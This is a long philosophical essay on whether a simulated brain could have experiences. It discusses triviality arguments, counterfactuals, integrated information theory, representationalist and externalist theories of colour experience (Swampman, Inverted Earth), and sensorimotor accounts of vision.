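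Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that the dictionary records only what happened on one occasion. A machine that alternates between A and B *would* go to B whenever it was in A, however it came to be in A. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, the stone might have gone into a state that isn't in the dictionary. Many machines also have states that they don't visit on a given run, and the dictionary doesn't match those states to anything in the stone. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃" isn't a natural state of a stone, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

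Chalmers then admits that these objections accomplish little. He proves that any object with a clock and a dial satisfies his stricter conditions for implementing every machine without input. A clock here is a part that runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in whichever position someone sets it to. Most objects, including the stone, probably have parts like these (a scratch on the surface can serve as a dial). He concludes that machines without input have too little structure to be models of a mind, because each one just follows a sequence of states that eventually enters a loop.

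Adding an input changes the situation. If the two-state machine has a brake, it changes state when the brake is off and stays in its current state when the brake is on. Starting from A, it leaves A only when the brake is off.

| Brake at the three steps | States of the machine | What the dictionary gives for the stone |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | A, B, A, B | A, B, A, B |
| off, on, off | A, B, B, A | nothing |
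| on, on, on | A, A, A, A | nothing |

Three steps allow 2³ = 8 sequences of braking, and the dictionary covers only one of them. A hundred steps allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. We could count a tap with a hammer as the brake, but there is no reason to expect a tapped stone to enter the states that the machine's rules require. Ruth's simulation has to meet much stricter requirements. It receives signals along a great many simulated nerve fibres, and each of its billions of simulated neurons needs its own counterpart in the computer. A stone falls far short of these requirements, so the triviality argument fails against any functionalist who requires a system to have the right behaviour even for inputs it never receives.

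### Deleting what never happens

That requirement implies that the simulation has Ruth's experience, and the stone lacks it, partly because of what each would have done if things had gone differently. Mark Bishop thinks this is absurd. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he imagines a robot whose program copies the fine-grained organisation of something conscious. The robot looks at a red square that never moves or changes, and it keeps reporting the colour. Its program contains many branches that it would follow if it saw something else. An engineer replaces each branching step with one that always goes the way this run goes, and the robot continues to say "red" throughout. By the end, the robot is stepping through a fixed list of states, which a stone with a suitable dictionary can also do.

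If the original robot saw red and the final one sees nothing, its experience must have changed at some stage. But at each stage the engineer removed only something the robot was never going to do. Bishop concludes that experience can't depend on such things, so a functionalist who attributes experience to the first robot must also attribute it to the last one and to the stone.

According to Bishop, Chalmers answers that the case differs from the gradual replacement of Ruth's neurons, because the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replies by imagining a broken link between the first robot's camera and the memory that stores its image, so the memory holds a red square whatever is in front of the camera. That robot isn't sensitive to its input either, and surely it doesn't stop having experiences just because the link has broken.

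The broken camera is a weaker case than Bishop needs, because it cuts the robot off from the square but leaves everything behind the camera working. If somebody altered the stored image, or any later state, the rest of the program would respond, whereas nothing in the final robot would respond to such a change. Each of the engineer's changes also removes something that did happen. The original program checked the colour and went one way *because* it was red, while the edited program goes that way without checking. So a functionalist can say that the robot loses its experience as it loses these causal connections. The halfway stage isn't absurd, because half of the robot's reports no longer come from a process that could have found out whether they were true, so the robot isn't a rational subject who is strangely wrong about what it sees.

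Bishop could make the case harder for functionalists by leaving every check in place and deleting only the instructions that would have run if a check had come out differently. Everything that happens would then be the same, and only what the program would have done in other circumstances would change. A functionalist who says this makes no difference to experience has to explain how many such instructions can be deleted before it does. The alternative is to say that experience does change, which is hard to believe when nothing that happens is different. Chalmers's principle doesn't settle the question, because it covers only systems with the same organisation.

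### Who decides what a voltage stands for?

A machine that responds correctly to every input can still seem to need an interpreter. Bishop and Nasuto give the example of an electronic gate with two inputs and one output.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading 5 V as "true" | Reading 0 V as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
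| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes "and" on the first reading, since its output is true only when both inputs are, and "or" on the second. Both readings are correct for every possible input, so Chalmers's requirement excludes neither.

Lerchner builds a general argument on examples like this. His own example is a device that steps through a series of voltages, which we could read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or stock prices. He argues that a physical process counts as a computation only if somebody divides a continuous range of voltages into a few symbols, deciding for instance that 2.0 and 2.1 volts count as the same symbol. This person, whom he calls the mapmaker, needs concepts and gets them from experience. He concludes that experience comes before computation, and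 that functionalists have the order backwards when they try to derive experience from computation.

He applies the argument to robots as well. A robot's sensors turn light and heat into numbers, its program manipulates only numbers, and its motors turn the results into movement. In his view, connecting Ruth's simulation to a camera doesn't give it an experience, just as connecting a weather model to live instruments doesn't turn it into an atmosphere. Searle had said much the same about robots, arguing that a camera would only supply more symbols to manipulate.

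Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner has confused two ways of describing a machine. One is to attach labels, as when we call 5 volts "true". Labels are arbitrary, and experience should not depend on them. The other is to say which states of the machine cause which others, and such a description can be wrong. For example, we can test the claim that holding one wire at 5 volts will turn off a second wire. The circuit also responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, provided that both open the same switch, whether or not anyone has ever looked at it. On this account, the two readings of the gate give different names to the same organisation.

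This answers the example of the gate, but a slightly different gate is harder to explain away. Suppose that its wires can be low, medium or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes "and" if we group medium with low, and "or" if we group medium with high. Both groupings are correct for every input, and they don't just swap the names. Shagrir argues that cases in which one physical system carries out several computations at once undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind, because the system would seem to have several minds. The problem is smaller for a system as complicated as a brain, since, as Bishop and Nasuto themselves note, more complex logical systems allow fewer consistent readings. But it doesn't disappear, and functionalists still need a rule for which grouping counts.

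Bishop and Nasuto also reply directly to Kanai's approach. They agree that voltages change other voltages without any help from us, but argue that "the right causal organisation" is a type, types are abstract, and so someone still has to say which systems belong to it. This objection fails because it applies equally to their own proposal. They think consciousness requires a living body's chemistry, which continually makes and repairs itself, and "systems that make and repair themselves" is also a type. If a bacterium belongs to that type whether or not anyone says so, a computer can have a certain causal organisation in the same way. Their further claim, that only a living thing has anything at stake, is a separate argument.

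Lerchner also argues from causation. A gate in a computer switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, never because something hurts, and it would switch in the same way if the symbols meant nothing. That is true, but a neuron in Ruth's brain fires because charged atoms have crossed its membrane, and nobody examining that one neuron will find it firing because something hurts either. If her pain can still have effects because it consists in what many neurons are doing together, then Lerchner needs another reason why a pain couldn't consist in what many gates are doing together.

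### What the computer is physically doing

Ma and Kanai concede that a simulation might show all the right dependencies among its variables and still lack the causal powers of the thing it simulates. For some critics, this is the main problem, regardless of whether anyone interprets the computer. They think experience depends on the physical causes at work in a system, and that those in a computer are nothing like those in a brain.

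The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the most detailed theory of this kind, integrated information theory. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system forms a single whole. To find Φ, one looks for the way of cutting the system in two that least changes how its parts affect one another. Φ is the size of that change. If some cut changes nothing, then according to the theory the system as a whole has no experience, though a piece of it might.

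Kanai and Ma's very small machine shows how, under integrated information theory, two devices with the same outputs can differ in whether they have experiences. In one version, two registers, x and y, depend on each other, so a cut in either direction changes what the machine does. In the long circuit, signals only travel forwards, so cutting the links from later components to earlier ones changes nothing, and Φ is zero. The theory implies that the two registers have a very small amount of experience, which many people find hard to accept.

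An ordinary computer is more complicated than the long circuit, but supporters of the theory expect a similar result. Each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the physical layout stays the same whether the computer is simulating Ruth or the weather. Their analysis divides the hardware into many small pieces, each with very little integration, and nothing in it corresponds to Ruth's brain as a whole. On their view, the program would have none of her experience in any of the set-ups, though a machine whose physical parts affect one another as her neurons do might have all of it. So a supporter of the theory can accept much of Chalmers's story about replacing neurons with chips, but disagree with him about what happens when a single processor, or a single clerk, takes over all the work.

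The theory does not support Bishop, however, because it makes experience depend on unrealised possibilities, as Chalmers's account does. How much one part affects another depends on what would happen if the first were in a different state. The objection that only actual events can matter therefore counts against the leading physical alternative to functionalism as well as against functionalism itself.

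The computer scientist Eray Özkural takes an intermediate position in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2012). He holds that a simulation would probably feel something, but not what we feel. He therefore answers yes to the existence question but disagrees with Chalmers on the character question. This view is attractive if experience depends on both what a process does and what it physically is, since a computer simulating Ruth would match her in the first respect but not the second.

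*We are not living in a simulation* considers a possibility like this and rejects it, because our feelings make sense of what we do. Someone with the qualia of a computer chip who stepped outside on a scorching day might feel purple instead of hot, and then she couldn't explain why she went back indoors. But Ruth's simulation would go indoors and explain that it was hot, because Ruth would. If Özkural is right, the simulation is systematically mistaken about what its experiences are like. Chalmers designed his switching argument to make such mistakes hard to believe in, so the middle position has to reject the argument's premise that a rational person would notice.

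### Where a program could get its meaning

Bishop described a chess program connected to a strip of coloured lamps as part of an art installation. Each lamp shows the value of the piece on one square, and everything inside the program happens just as it does when the program plays chess. Ma and Kanai can say that the program has the same causal organisation in both cases, whatever anyone calls it, but they can't so easily say that it is about chess. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the two issues. On its account, the question of which mappings from a physical system to a computation we should allow is closely related to what the system's states represent.

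The same question arises for Ruth's simulation. When it enters the state her brain was in as she looked at the tomato, something has to make that a state of seeing red, and an engineer's label on a screen isn't enough. It could be the system's own structure. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that the pattern of effects a system's parts have on one another determines what its experience is like, and that nothing outside is needed to give it a meaning. Tomatoes helped to shape the connections in Ruth's visual system, but on this view her experience depends only on the connections and their current state, so a system with the same physical connections in the same state would see red even in a sealed box. These supporters think an ordinary computer has the wrong wiring to see red, and that giving it a robot body in a real kitchen wouldn't change that.

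The other possible source is the system's relations to the world, which needn't depend on an interpreter either. A thermometer's reading goes up with the temperature whether or not anybody looks at it, and Ma and Kanai explicitly allow that such causal relations could help determine what a system computes. Lerchner grants that a camera could connect a robot's symbols to the things they refer to, though he denies that this would make the robot feel anything.

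The gate that is both "and" and "or" suggests why structure might not be enough. Its pattern of causes stays the same when "true" and "false" are swapped, so the pattern doesn't determine which is which. If Ruth's brain states when she sees colours had the same symmetry, so that red and green could be swapped without changing any of the relations between states, then nothing inside her head would make one of them red, and something outside it would have to. If the relations are asymmetric, for example because she can distinguish more shades of one colour than of the other, the structure might pick out red by itself.

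## The view that experience gets its content from the world

If nothing inside Ruth's head makes a brain state one of red rather than green, then perhaps her dealings with red things do. Several philosophers hold a view like this, and their work supplies the parts of an argument that a mind with no surroundings would feel nothing:

1. A pattern of activity, considered by itself, has no definite meaning.
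2. An experience has definite content. When Ruth looks at the tomato, it seems to her that something red and round is there, and not something green and square.
3. A state gets its content from what it tracks (as a thermometer's reading tracks the temperature) and from what it is used for.
4. So a pattern that tracks nothing and has no use is not an experience.

Putnam's stone and the gate that is both "and" and "or" support the claim about patterns. Dretske makes the same point about thoughts in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing*. He writes that thoughts are in the head as words are in books, but that what gives them their content is elsewhere.

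The first three steps concern what makes an experience one of red rather than green, which is the character question. Only the conclusion concerns the existence question, and it needs the further premise that every experience has content. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that an isolated simulation has no experience *of* a red, round thing. The simulation might still feel something that isn't about anything, as people can be depressed about nothing in particular.

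Intentionalists accept the further premise. They hold that what an experience is like consists entirely in how it represents things as being. This view fits sight better than it fits pains and moods. Tye says that a pain represents damage to part of the body, and that an anxious mood represents the whole world as dangerous. Critics reply that a complete description of the damage would still leave out how the pain feels. If they are right about pain and the rest of the argument is sound, an isolated simulation of Ruth couldn't see a tomato but might still feel pain.

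### Looking through experience

The usual reason for thinking that seeing consists in representing comes from an exercise Ruth can try herself. She looks at the tomato, then tries to shift her attention to her experience of it, and finds that she is examining the tomato's colour and shape again. Someone looking at a painting of a unicorn can attend either to the unicorn's horn or to the paint, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman thought that experience has nothing like the paint to attend to. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. *Transparent Experience and the Availability of Qualia* argues against the conclusion people draw from transparency, but explains that it is appealing because people who look carefully don't seem to find any qualia, so getting rid of them seems to take almost no work.

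Dretske and Tye infer that the qualities Ruth is aware of belong to the tomato. In Tye's words, "phenomenal character is in the world". If he is right, what it is like to see the tomato depends on a property of its skin.

Sacchi and Voltolini (2017), in *Against Phenomenal Externalism*, reply that the inference leaves out a possibility. Even if the redness belongs to the tomato, it could appear in a reddish manner to one person and in a bluish manner to another. Different properties can also appear in the same manner, as when the differently coloured dots of a pointillist picture merge into one even colour. These manners would be properties of the experience, and they needn't depend on anything outside the head. Sacchi and Voltolini think we can notice them with some effort, for example by comparing how the sky's blue appears when we daydream with how it appears when we concentrate on it.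 Blurred vision seems a better example. When Ruth takes off her glasses, a tree looks blurry, but the tree itself doesn't seem to her to have become fuzzy. Intentionalists say her experience now represents the tree's edges less precisely, which is at least a possible description.

Transparency is good evidence about how experience seems. But a tomato in a dream also seems to have its colour on its skin, even though no tomato is there. So attending to an experience can't show whether the colour belongs to anything outside the mind.

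Tye also argues that if the felt redness belonged to Ruth's experience while seeming to belong to the tomato, everyday perception would be one enormous mistake. Sacchi and Voltolini answer that a manner of appearing attributes nothing false to the tomato, because it is only the way the tomato's own redness appears. This answer works only if the manner doesn't itself seem to be spread over the tomato, and to most people it probably does. But Tye's argument is still weak, because a widespread mistake about colour would hardly be surprising, and many people since Galileo have thought that we make one.

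### How a brain state comes to be about red

Dretske's theory explains how a physical state can be about something without anyone interpreting it. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* summarises the theory as the claims that all mental facts are facts about representation and that all facts about representation are facts about informational functions. A state represents redness if it has the function of indicating redness.

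A car's fuel gauge shows why the word "function" matters. The needle's position indicates how much fuel is in the tank, because the fuel level controls it. It also indicates the current in the wire behind the dashboard. But the gauge's function is to indicate fuel, not current, because that is why the makers put it there. If the needle sticks at "full" when the tank is empty, the gauge no longer indicates the fuel level, but it still has the function of doing so, and it therefore misrepresents the level.

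Ruth's visual system got its functions from natural selection rather than from a maker. Suppose that a certain state of the visual system, S, tended to occur in her ancestors when something red was in view. Ancestors with this mechanism did better because S carried that information, which helped them find ripe fruit, for example, and so the mechanism spread. Ruth inherited it, so S has the function of indicating red in her. Dretske calls such functions systemic, and distinguishes them from functions that a state acquires through an individual's learning, as when a gardener learns to recognise one variety of tomato by its shade.

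Fuel gauges have a function but feel nothing, so having a function can't be enough for experience. Pautz explains in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism* that Dretske also requires access, meaning that the state must be suitably available to thought and reasoning. Tye has a similar condition. On these accounts, tracking determines which experience Ruth has, and access distinguishes an experience from an unconscious state that tracks the same thing. Tracking matters to whether Ruth has an experience at all only because, without it, thought would have nothing to access.

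On this view, colours are physical properties of surfaces. Redness is a type of reflectance, which is the proportion of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Experiencing the tomato as Ruth does consists in being in an accessible state whose function is to track that reflectance together with roundness at a certain place. Lycan holds a broadly similar account.

Dretske and Tye can explain hallucinations in the same way as dreams. If Ruth hallucinates a tomato during a fever, she experiences red because S still has the function of indicating red, just as the stuck gauge still has the function of indicating fuel. The same explanation applies to hallucinations that a drug or an electrode causes in someone with an ordinary past. Only a brain whose states never had such functions could be a problem for the theory.

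### Swampman

Donald Davidson described a creature with such a brain in 1987, in *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning destroys Davidson's body as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, greets them in English and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson denied that it recognises anyone, because it has never met anyone. He also couldn't see how it could mean anything by its words, or have any thoughts, since it never learned the words in connection with the things they stand for.

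Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, but Dretske's theory extends the result to experience. Under this theory, Swampman's brain states have no systemic functions because it did not inherit them from ancestors. They therefore represent nothing, and Swampman has no experiences. If the theory covers pain, a Swamp-Ruth who appeared with her hand on a hot pan would snatch it away and scream like Ruth but feel nothing. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, counts Swampman among the main objections to explaining representation through selection history.

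Dretske accepts the result and tries to make it less shocking. He imagines a whirlwind that assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of his Toyota. The copy has something that looks like a fuel gauge, but in his view it doesn't represent the fuel level, because nothing gave it that function. Similarly, an exact copy of a heart that appeared by chance would arguably not be a heart, since it didn't evolve to pump blood. If our first reaction to such duplicates is wrong, perhaps our first reaction to Swampman is wrong too. Pautz suggests the reply that after a moment's thought we give up the idea that the copy's gauge represents the fuel level, but the idea that Swampman feels pain persists however long we think. There is also much less at stake with the car, since a driver could rely on the copy's needle just as well, whereas Ruth is in agony and Swamp-Ruth supposedly feels nothing.

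Dretske concedes that it seems obvious that physical duplicates feel the same. His main defence is that the best physical explanation of experience conflicts with this intuition, and that a good theory can outweigh an intuition. Lycan adds that appealing to the intuition assumes what externalists deny. Although Pautz is an internalist, he thinks that reflection alone gives no support to internalism, and that the case against externalism has to come from experiments.

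A tracking theory can also leave out history, so that a state represents whatever *would* cause it under the best conditions for perceiving. Swampman's eyes work, and red things would put its brain into state S, so on this view it sees red as well as anyone. But a defender of this view has to explain which conditions are best for a creature that neither evolved nor was designed. The answer may be fairly clear for a Swampman that walks and sees, but it is hard to see what it could be for a brain with no eyes. Tye moved in the other direction and adopted a historical theory in 2012.

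A third option is to let Swampman catch up. Davidson says in a footnote that an accidental creature could think, and that it simply needs time to build up a history of contact with things. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends a related condition, under which a structure has content only if there is a causal reason for its *continued* presence that gives it a function. Perhaps S could meet this after Swampman had spent some weeks finding ripe fruit with its help. Applied to experience, this has an odd consequence. At some point Swampman would start to feel things, and the start wouldn't have to coincide with any distinctive change in its brain. (A scanned copy of Ruth's brain is a less clear case than Swampman, because its states match hers for a reason, and it might inherit their functions.)

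### Inverted Earth

Swampman tests whether a creature with no history has experiences at all. Block (1990) addressed the character question with a different thought experiment in *Inverted Earth*, arguing that what an experience is like isn't the same thing as what it represents. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The people there also swap their colour words, and call their yellow sky "blue". Scientists drug Ruth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change her skin colour so that her body will look normal to her, and take her there. When she wakes up, the yellow sky puts her brain into the state that a blue sky used to, and she notices no difference.

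On the first morning her experience is presumably wrong, since it represents a yellow sky as blue. But she lives there for the rest of her life. *inverted earth* (2009), a set of notes on the argument, identifies as crucial the thought that conditions on Inverted Earth eventually become normal for the traveller. Her brain state when she looks at the sky then represents yellow, because yellow things normally cause it. If the sky still looks to her as it always did, the content of her experience has changed while its felt character has stayed the same. So the content can't be what makes it feel as it does.

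Bartlett points out in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that a theory based on evolutionary history, like Dretske's, can agree that Ruth's experience stays the same, because it can deny that the content changes. Evolution gave the state its function long before she was born, and moving her to another planet doesn't change that. On this view, she sees the sky in the wrong colour for the rest of her life, even if she gets on well with her neighbours. *On the Asymmetry between Twin Earth and Inverted Earth* makes this easier to accept by comparing her with a traveller who finds a lookalike liquid in place of water. That traveller can see the liquid, but Ruth's lenses prevent her from seeing the colours of things at all, and it is implausible that this defect would go away just because she had worn them for a long time.

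Other externalists could say that both the content and the felt character change. Bain (2007), in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, calls the issue of whether the content changes the "visual change question", and objections to answering "yes" have accumulated since Block raised it. Anyone who thinks the felt character changes has to accept that the sky goes from looking blue to looking yellow without Ruth ever noticing. Perhaps her memories change at the same time, so she has nothing to compare the new sky with. A change over decades is easier to miss than a sudden one, but an unnoticed change this large still conflicts with the spirit of Chalmers's premise that people notice large changes in their experience.

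Pautz describes a version of the case that the appeal to evolution can't handle in the same way. In it, a species physically identical to ours evolved on Inverted Earth, under strange light that always made yellow surfaces send "blue" light to the eye. State S therefore has the function of tracking yellow in them and blue in us. A historical tracking theory implies that a person there and a person here could be alike in every molecule, yet have different colour experiences when looking at the sky. This counts against the theory only if one already believes that identical brains must have identical experiences. Block assumed this in his own argument, writing that "we can assume the supervenience of qualia on the brain".

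Speaks (2009), in *Conflicts between internalism about phenomenal character, externalism about content, and intentionalism*, sharpens the disagreement by imagining a person with two brain states, one that goes with seeing red in most of us and one that goes with seeing green. In her, both have the function of indicating orange, and she switches rapidly between them while staring at a wall. If experience depends on the brain alone, the wall seems to her to flash red and green. If content depends on what the states track, she represents the wall as a steady orange. Speaks thinks nobody could have both the flashing experience and the steady content, and since he accepts internalism, he rejects the tracking theories.

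One can block the example by saying that a state represents a colour only if it occurs when, and only when, that colour is present. Neither state would then represent orange, because each sometimes fails to occur when orange is there. But Speaks finds that this rule also has a strange result. Suppose a person has one state for yellow, one for orange, and two for red, either of which can occur when red is present. As a screen changes from yellow to orange to red, it will seem to her to have one colour, then another, and then none.

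A committed tracking theorist can avoid the first problem by denying that the wall seems to flash. On this view, it looks steadily orange to her even though her brain is alternating between two very different states. That would be surprising. Similar mismatches between what a brain tracks and how it responds occur in real people, so experiments can examine them.

### Blue, purple and green

Pautz bases his main objection to externalism on such mismatches. A blue patch looks more like a purple one than like a green one. If the felt character of these color experiences comes entirely from the surface properties they track, then the blue surface should also be more like the purple surface than the green one in those properties. Roughly speaking, though, a blue surface reflects mostly short wavelengths and a green one mostly middle wavelengths, while a purple surface reflects light from both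 ends of the visible range. If anything, the blue surface's reflectance is closer to the green one's.

The brain's responses do match how the colours look. Brouwer and Heeger compared whole patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex involved in colour vision. They found that similar colours produce similar patterns, and that arranging the patterns by similarity gives a circle like the colour wheel. Wavelengths form a line, with red at one end and violet at the other, so the circle can't come from the order of the wavelengths.

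| What one compares | Which is closer to blue |
|---|---|
| How the colours look | purple |
| How the surfaces reflect light | green, if either |
| Patterns of activity in V4 | purple |

Pautz finds similar results for other senses. The chemical properties of odours are a poor guide to which ones smell alike, while patterns in the olfactory system are a good guide. Researchers have reported a comparable match between brain activity and taste. The ratio between how loud two sounds seem also differs from the ratio between their physical intensities.

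Pautz's argument depends on both the mismatch between experience and the outside property and the match between experience and the brain. Showing only that a difference in experience always comes with some difference in the brain would prove little, because externalists expect this too. In *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* (2014), he complains that both sides have spent their time on intuitions about brains in vats and missed this evidence.

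An externalist could look for a better external property by grouping surfaces according to how they affect the three kinds of colour receptor in the eye, rather than comparing their reflectances wavelength by wavelength. Blue and purple may well be similar on some groupings of this kind. Such a grouping would still be a fact about surfaces, but the only reason for choosing it is that human visual systems respond that way, so the similarity seems to be explained by something inside the perceiver after all.

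William Fish, another externalist, describes brain activity as selectively detecting the outside properties that make up an experience's felt character. This explains why changing someone's brain changes what they see, since it changes which properties they detect. But it doesn't obviously explain why two unlike properties should look alike when someone detects them.

The four-step argument allows more answers here than Tye's theory does, because it takes content to come partly from what a state is used for. If Ruth's brain handles blue and purple in similar ways, so that she confuses them more easily and sorts them together, that similarity could be part of how she uses the two states. This seems the most promising answer, though it means giving up the claim that felt character is all "in the world".

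Pautz's evidence counts strongly against the claim that tracked properties alone determine what colours and smells are like, but it has almost no bearing on whether a system has any experience at all. Everyone in these studies had a body, ordinary senses and a lifetime of looking at things. The results fit the view that brain organisation determines which experience a person has, but they also fit the view that a person needs some connection to the world to have any experience. The patterns in an isolated copy of Ruth's brain would be similar to one another in the same ways as the patterns in hers, and the data don't indicate whether the copy would feel anything.

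### Other arguments for phenomenal externalism

Sacchi and Voltolini count the arguments from transparency and from error among the five best arguments for phenomenal externalism. They leave out any argument that simply assumes both intentionalism and the claim that content depends on the world, because those two assumptions together already include the conclusion.

Internalists often argue that someone moved to a suitable twin planet would have the same experiences as before, because she couldn't tell the new ones from the old. Lycan defends externalism by replying that the same reasoning fails for thoughts. A person on a planet where a lookalike liquid fills the lakes can't tell by introspection that her thoughts are about that liquid and not about water, but most philosophers accept that they are. Sacchi and Voltolini answer that experience is different, because two experiences that feel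 exactly the same have the same felt character. That is true, but the externalist's point is that failing to notice a difference doesn't show that two experiences feel the same. Sacchi and Voltolini themselves accept that people can miss changes in their experience. Their answer therefore defends internalism against Lycan's analogy, which is all they claim for it, but gives no reason to believe internalism.

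M. G. F. Martin argues that seeing one apple and seeing another that looks exactly like it are different experiences, because a different apple is present to the mind in each. A hallucination presents no apple, so it lacks something that both of those experiences have. Sacchi and Voltolini consider several things that "present to the mind" could mean, such as seeming to be out there or appearing vividly, and find that none of them distinguishes the two apples. They compare the apples to a pain in the left toe and a pain in the right toe, which they say feel the same. That is a poor comparison, because where a pain seems to be is surely part of how it feels, but their main point doesn't depend on it. If swapping the apples makes no difference to what it is like for Ruth, then the difference Martin has found between her experiences doesn't bear on whether a simulation feels anything or on what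 it feels.

The remaining argument, also from Lycan, is that felt qualities would be weird, ghostly things if they belonged to experiences and not to objects in the world. Sacchi and Voltolini reply that these qualities could be ordinary physical properties of the brain. Whether they are is a hard question, but externalists need to do more than call the alternative to their view weird.

They conclude that none of the five arguments works, and that internalism, which is intuitive and which many neuroscientists favour, should stand until someone finds a better argument against it. They offer no argument for internalism. Their verdicts on the five seem mostly right, but they don't discuss an argument about shape that Pautz, who does not want to be an externalist, thinks is the best argument for externalism.

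### How could an isolated brain experience something round?

Pautz uses a brain in a vat to test externalism, but the example is a problem for internalists too. Suppose this brain has no eyes or body but happens to spend five minutes in exactly the neural state your brain is in when you look at a tomato. On the internalist view, it has your experience, and that experience is of something round. Pautz thinks that no one could have exactly that experience while it seemed to them that, say, a triangle was moving to the right. He tests this by imagining a planet where tomatoes are egg-shaped but cause in people there the experience that round tomatoes cause in us. Saying that these people see their tomatoes as slightly rounder than they are is more natural than saying that the experience is no longer of something round.

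So the brain in the vat somehow represents roundness, even though nothing in it is round in the relevant way and nothing round has ever affected it. Its neural state would track round things if someone connected it to eyes in the usual way, but with different connections it would track triangles, or even patterns of bits in a computer. No physical relation seems to link this brain to roundness in particular. Pautz concludes that internalists have to treat representing roundness as a relation that can't be explained in terms of any physical relation.

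Internalists have replied in several ways. One reply is that the isolated brain's experience has no content, although it is just like yours. Pautz objects that we would then have no reason to call the experience a hallucination, since it wouldn't get anything wrong. Another is that the brain's private visual field really contains a round, reddish item, but a surgeon would find no such thing. A third reply appeals to structure, as supporters of integrated information theory do. If the brain's states for neighbouring positions are linked more closely than its states for distant ones, the links might amount to a map of space. This would narrow down the experience's content, but probably not enough. The letters b and d have the same distances between their parts, so links that record only distances can't make an experience one of b rather than d.

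Chalmers suspects, on the basis of modern physics, that nothing in the world has shapes of quite the kind we seem to see, though externalists take it for granted that things do. If he is right, nobody has ever tracked roundness as we see it, so externalists can't explain our experience of it by tracking.

Pautz himself accepts that the relation is irreducible and adds that brain states ground it. On his view, being in a certain neural state makes it the case that one represents roundness, and there is no deeper account of why. He calls this view defensible, but in his earlier paper on armchair arguments he described such connections as "danglers" that "cry out for explanation", and they seem no less mysterious now. A computational functionalist who thinks that Ruth's simulation sees a round tomato without any input has the same problem, with patterns of voltage in place of neural firing.

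A tracking theorist has a much simpler explanation. Ruth's state is about roundness because round things normally cause it, and because it leads her to treat what is in front of her as round, for example by curving her fingers before she picks it up.

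## The view that experience needs a body that acts and has something at stake

Ruth curves her fingers before they reach the tomato because she knows, without thinking about it, how the look of a thing relates to the movements of her hand. O'Regan and Noë base their theory of perception on this kind of knowledge. Other writers start from the fact that her body will die unless she keeps it fed, warm and out of danger. The word "embodiment" covers both ideas, but they are independent, since a factory robot arm can act with nothing at stake and a patient can have a life at stake while unable to move.

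### Seeing as exploring

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, begin by pointing out that nothing in a nerve signal from the eye marks it as visual, just as nothing in a signal from the skin marks it as touch. The signals arrive in different parts of the brain, but this doesn't explain why activity in one part feels like seeing and activity in another feels like being touched.

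They answer that the senses obey different rules, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. These are the regular ways in which sensory input changes when a person moves. The image on Ruth's retina expands when she walks forwards, contracts when she steps back, and goes blank when she blinks. Blinking doesn't affect a sound, but turning her head changes the delay between the sound reaching one ear and the other, and walking towards the source makes the sound louder without changing its pitch.

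O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel when a sea monster scrambles its cables, so that the lights on the control panel no longer make sense. The engineers can still press levers and watch what changes to work out which lights belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms.

Shape works in the same way. Suppose a round dinner plate lies on the table and Ruth looks down at it at an angle of 30° to the tabletop. The plate's image is an ellipse. If the plate is small compared with her distance from it, then

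height of image ÷ width of image = (depth of plate ÷ width of plate) × sin(viewing angle),

which for the round plate is 1 × sin 30° = 0.5. Beside it is an oval dish, twice as long as it is wide, which points straight at her. For the dish the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, a perfect circle. So from her chair the oval dish produces a round image and the round plate produces an oval one, and she has to move to find out which is which.

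| Where Ruth is | Height ÷ width, round plate | Height ÷ width, oval dish |
|---|---|---|
| In her chair, looking down at 30° | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leaning over from her chair to look straight down | 1 | 2 |
| A quarter of the way round the table, looking down at 30° | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When Ruth walks round the table, the image of the plate keeps its proportions but the image of the dish changes. Both images change when she raises or lowers her head. O'Regan and Noë hold that the visual quality of a shape is the whole set of these possible distortions, including those she would see from places where she isn't standing. Touch follows different rules. If she shuts her eyes and runs a finger round the rim of the plate, the height of her head and the lighting make no difference.

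Most people learned the visual rules too early to remember doing so. O'Regan and Noë mention a patient who was born blind with cataracts and, after gaining sight, was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned.

Some of the rules hold whatever code the brain uses. If Ruth moves her eye along a very long straight edge, the same receptors stay on the edge, so the signal to her brain doesn't change. This would be true even if somebody had scrambled her optic nerve. With the gate that computes both "and" and "or", swapping the labels left no way to choose between the two readings. But relabelling the states in Ruth's head doesn't change the rule for straight edges, so the rule can help to make a state one of straightness without anybody interpreting it.

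### Seeing with the skin

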